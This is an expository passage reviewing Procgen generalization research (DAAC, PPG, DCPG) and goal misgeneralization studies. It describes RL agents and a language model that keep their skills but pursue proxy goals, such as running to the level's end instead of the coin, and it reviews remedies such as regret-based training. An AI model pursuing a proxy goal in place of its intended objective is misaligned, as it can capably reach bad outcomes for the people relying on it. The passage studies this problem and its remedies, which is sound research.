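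Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they "lack a firm theoretical argument" for why predicting the advantage improves generalization. Predicting it might discourage the network from memorizing episode length, or the advantage might track the underlying state of the game more closely than it tracks the game's visual appearance.

### A shared network takes the lead

The top two teams for generalization in the 2020 Procgen contest both used variants of PPG, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reran several methods using the same hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) for all games. On unseen levels, DAAC scored 136.7, down from its original 162.3, while PPG scored 160.3.

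Most of the drop comes from Plunder, where DAAC scored 5.6 in the new runs and 20.7 in the original ones. That difference alone lowers the average by about 18 points. Moon and colleagues state that the original results used different hyperparameters for each game, but the appendix to the original paper lists one set for all games. The code that Raileanu and Fergus released does offer per-game settings as an option. Whatever the cause, the method seems sensitive to such choices. In *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them*, Eimer reports that automated tuning with only 64 runs improved on IDAAC's hand-tuned defaults, but also that performance can be up to eight times worse on seeds not used for tuning.

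Moon and colleagues attribute the problem to how the critic learns. For pairs of states, they measured whether an update that reduces the value error in one state also reduces it in the other. Updates were less consistent across states when PPG trained on more levels, which suggests that the critic was memorizing individual states. Penalizing large value estimates improved scores on both training and unseen levels.

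Their method, DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient), uses a single shared network again but updates the critic less often and on more data at a time. It scored 184.5, and a version that also learns to recognize valid transitions between game states scored 202.2, roughly twice PPO's score. Sharing a network therefore doesn't prevent good generalization, as long as the value training that shapes its features uses enough varied data. DAAC still did best on CoinRun, scoring 9.3 against 8.4 for the improved DCPG and 8.8 for PPO.

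### What the two representations contain

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry more directly by measuring the information in each network's features. They split PPO's network on Procgen and found that, compared with the shared features, the actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was playing, and the critic's contained 35% more. The split agents also outperformed shared networks with four times as many weights, so the benefit didn't come from network size.

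They also proved a bound that connects this information to generalization:

$$\text{generalization gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ is twice the largest possible value (not the discriminator's output), and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the level. In Ninja, $D$ is 20. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, the mutual information is $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, and the gap can be at most 4.6 points. With 20% less information, the limit falls only to 4.1. The bound guarantees a gap of zero when the features contain no level information, but we can infer little from it about how much a modest reduction helps.

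These results support the asymmetry but complicate the rest of the argument. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared ones, so value information is not harmful in itself. Garcin and colleagues found that PPG's value training helped when it used large, varied batches, and conclude that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns value. This would also explain DCPG's success.

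Their findings weaken the case for DAAC specifically. Adding advantage prediction to the actor did not noticeably change performance, whereas data augmentation improved training and test scores for all three algorithms they studied. Separating PPO's networks alone also improved both scores, although DAAC had added its extra loss because separation alone had failed. Differences in implementation or hyperparameters may explain the disagreement.

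### Work in 2026

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way level-dependent values can harm training. In the earlier Ninja example, the critic predicts 9.64 for both openings. If the algorithm calculates the advantage as the return minus this estimate, even a run with a wasted first step gets an advantage of about +0.12 in the black level, so the algorithm reinforces the mistake. In the blue level, a perfect run gets −0.13, so the algorithm discourages the right moves. These errors cancel in the average update for a fixed policy, but training follows individual samples, so the policy can take a much worse path.

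Their remedy is to give the critic an index number for the current level and withhold it from the actor. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so it can play unseen levels without an index. Across all 16 Procgen games, the better of two such designs raised the aggregate normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8% over a shared critic. Like Raileanu and Fergus, they hold that a critic needs level-specific information, but they attribute the harm to a critic that lacks it, even if no spurious features reach the policy.

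*WCM* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models in robotics, also suggests that overfitting "may be linked to the critic model". Setting the critic's estimates to zero improved performance on out-of-distribution tasks, while performance on familiar tasks remained comparable. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC to train a policy that picks optimization algorithms, citing the argument about level-specific details.

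Results from recent Procgen papers can't be added to the 2022 ranking, which DCPG led, because the papers use different settings and scales. For example, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a simplicity penalty on the actor improved generalization, but tests it on four games in the hard setting.

The older scores also need a better reference point than PPO. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that an agent choosing actions at random scored 3.15 on unseen levels of Heist. Raileanu and Fergus had reported 2.5 for PPO and 3.5 for IDAAC, which gives IDAAC a PPO-normalized score of 140% even though it may barely beat random play. The test levels and evaluation code differed, so the comparison is rough. Keshari also found that how an agent picks actions at test time can greatly affect its score. In Miner,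 PPO agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. DAAC's released code samples actions by default, and its evaluation doesn't override that setting.

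## Competent agents with the wrong goal

A higher score on unseen levels shows that an agent's skills carry over, but it doesn't always show what goal the agent is using them to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested skills and goals separately. They trained PPO agents on Procgen games in which another feature reliably appeared with the reward, then separated the two in the test levels. The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes, but they often went to the wrong place.

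### Two ways to fail

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent that is trained with a reward function $R$, the intended objective, and later meets conditions that differ in kind from training. It occurs when the agent gets little reward under $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward $R'$. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything effective.

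In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and kept losing points, even though its observations included the penalties.

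To make "appears to optimize" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau\,|\,R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau\,|\,d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with prior weights $\eta$. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the path's probability if the agent is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to observations without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

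The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the Procgen games they inferred the goal from the agents' behaviour.

They also give two necessary conditions for this failure. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills instead of memorizing action sequences, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition guarantees the failure, but the agent is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Because the failure requires robust skills, better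 generalization to new levels, which the NYU group worked on, can make it possible where an overfitted agent would have got stuck.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Each Procgen agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the generalization gap. Overfitting to individual levels is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results.

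In CoinRun, the coin was in its usual place during training, next to the wall at the right end of the level. In the test levels it was at a random reachable spot, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues made two versions of Maze, a game in which a mouse normally looks for cheese. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear in a wider area during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

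The other version removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem shows a misgeneralized goal only if the designer wanted lines.

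In Keys and Chests, the agent uses keys to open chests and earns a reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

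Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result with a different algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels. Their agents typically ran past a coin in the middle of a level. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so the coins they did collect must mostly have been in their path.

Small variations in the coin's position during training had a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. Even a few levels with the coin elsewhere provide evidence against running to the end, which a hundred million levels with the coin at the end do not. In the easy setting that the NYU group used, however, 2% would be only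 four levels, which an agent might memorize.

### Different proxies in actor and critic

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the CoinRun critic had learned. They compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then let agents pass through the end wall. Each of the 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, even though the critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall. They add that such a mismatch could produce the wrong behaviour even if the critic had learned the true value function.

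There are two reasons for some caution about this result. No agent had been beyond the wall in training, so both networks were extrapolating there. The critic also does not choose actions after training, so its proxy can affect behaviour only through what the actor learned from it earlier.

### What a good CoinRun score leaves open

In the appendix to their paper on separate networks, Raileanu and Fergus list CoinRun scores on unseen levels of 8.6 for PPO, 8.6 for UCB-DrAC and 9.4 for IDAAC. The coin is worth 10 points, so IDAAC's agents reached it in about 94% of levels and the others in about 86%. IDAAC's agents died or got stuck less often, but the scores don't show what they were heading for, since the coin is always at the end of the level.

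The NYU group's Procgen experiments all use standard levels, so they can't answer the question. A direct test would move the coin, run the trained PPO, UCB-DrAC and IDAAC agents, and compare their scores with the ones they get when the coin is invisible. Until someone runs this test, the likely effect of each remedy can only be inferred from its design.

Data augmentation removes only the dependencies that the designer declares irrelevant. Raileanu and colleagues require that the alterations used with DrAC's losses preserve the value and the right action. Moving the coin can change both, since the character must turn back if the coin is behind it. If a designer used images with the coin redrawn elsewhere as an augmentation, the losses would train the agent to act the same way wherever the coin is, and so to ignore the coin. Cutout could accidentally have the same effect whenever it covers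 the coin.

Augmentation could help when the proxy is visual. In the maze with the line and the gem, recolouring the training images would not change the right action, so colour jitter or random convolution should push the agent toward shape. But the designer has to know that the goal depends on shape. UCB-DrAC's bandit can't infer this from training returns, because an agent that follows colour gets as high a return in training as one that follows shape.

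In standard levels, heading for the coin and heading for the end produce the same advantages, so neither a separate critic network nor a loss for predicting the advantage trains the actor to prefer the coin.

In the agents that Langosco and colleagues studied, the actor and critic shared image-processing layers but behaved as if they had different goals, so sharing layers does not guarantee that both learn the same goal. Separating the networks could still change which proxy is easiest for the actor to learn, because the critic's training would no longer shape the actor's features. The critic's estimates would still affect the actor through the advantages.

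IDAAC might even make an agent more likely to learn the wrong goal. Raileanu and Fergus want a representation with only the features needed for the optimal policy. In standard CoinRun, the coin is hardly needed, since an agent can succeed by running right and avoiding obstacles. IDAAC's adversarial loss, which discourages features that reveal the order of observations, may add to the problem. The coin usually comes into view late in a training level, so a feature that detects it also reveals that the observation came late. This effect is probably small because the loss has little weight in training.

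### Remedies that need less foresight

Moving the coin during training works well, but the designer has to think of it first. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to leave this step to a language model. They paused the training of a PPO agent in Maze after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 descriptions of 300 runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

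The agent then played 158 mazes with the cheese in random places, without learning from them, and GPT-4 judged which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. They tested the method in ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could move in training. It improved test reward over ordinary training in seven settings and matched it in three. It brought no improvement when the cheese never left its corner. The method also requires the ability to generate mazes with displaced cheese, although it doesn't need the true reward in them.

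Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI to *CoinRun*, for what they call concept extrapolation. Their agent first trained on standard levels, then recorded images, without any reward information, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. From these images, the algorithm produced two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, either reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

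This agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for a rule of always moving right with random jumps. An agent that pursued both hypotheses equally, without a human choosing between them, got 65.4%. The gain is substantial, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, it had also practised in the changed environment.

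### Training on the levels with the most regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to search for levels that expose a proxy goal. Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, so rare levels have little effect on that average. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average during training, but it could lose nearly all of its return if the cheese is always elsewhere afterward.

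The researchers prove a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far a policy can fall short of the best possible return and still pass training. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy passes training but pursues the proxy later. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the algorithm and the network.

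Their alternative is to train against regret, which for a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret is the best possible expected return in a level minus the policy's own. The adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce it. The adversary would give the corner-seeking agent only mazes with displaced cheese, and the agent's average regret could rise from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result against this adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after training. This holds if the agent can observe the whole level and the adversary can choose any level that may occur later. The guarantee is weaker for partially observable games such as CoinRun.

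They tested the idea with PPO agents in three grid-world games modelled on the earlier experiments. With a fixed mix of levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method, which edited existing levels and used a solver to calculate regret exactly, worked in all three games even at 0.001%.

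Outside such simple games there is usually no solver, so the adversary must estimate the best possible return from the agent's past successes. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely got high returns by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were misleading and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. A simpler method, a variant of the Prioritized Level Replay that had combined well with UCB-DrAC, can only replay levels it has already sampled, so it doesn't help if the goal never moves in any of them. Level editing prevented the failure even in that case, provided the edits could move the goal. Both methods also need a correct reward in these unusual levels.

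Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed another drawback of regret in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The adversary keeps choosing the worst levels even after the agent's regret there is as low as it can get, so learning stagnates although the agent could still improve on other levels. Their refined algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn in such cases.

### Is it more than failure out of distribution?

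A sceptic could describe all these results without the word "goal", saying for example that the CoinRun agent learned to press "right", which worked in training and failed later. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that "go to the tall wall" would also explain the basic result, and they needed the permeable wall to rule it out for the actor.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires no internal representation of a goal, and they apply it to an image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. This broad definition covers much of what researchers already call reliance on spurious correlations. Their language-model example raises the same problem. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, the model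 still asked questions such as "What's 6?" We can describe this as a goal of asking at least one question, or just say that the model copied the pattern of the examples.

The usual reply, made by Langosco and colleagues, is that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent causes only accidents. The experiment with the spheres supports this, because the agent that followed the misleading bot did far worse than one acting at random. The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy, since training on more levels of the same kind reduces overfitting but did not make agents pursue the coin. It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it.

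Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning by Richard Ngo and colleagues that making capabilities more robust without fixing the goal could worsen outcomes. The warning applies in principle to methods like DrAC and IDAAC, but the harm depends on the task. In CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal only misses a coin, and a more skilful agent may even collect more coins on its way to the end. In the spheres task, an agent that followed the wrong bot more skilfully would collect more penalties.
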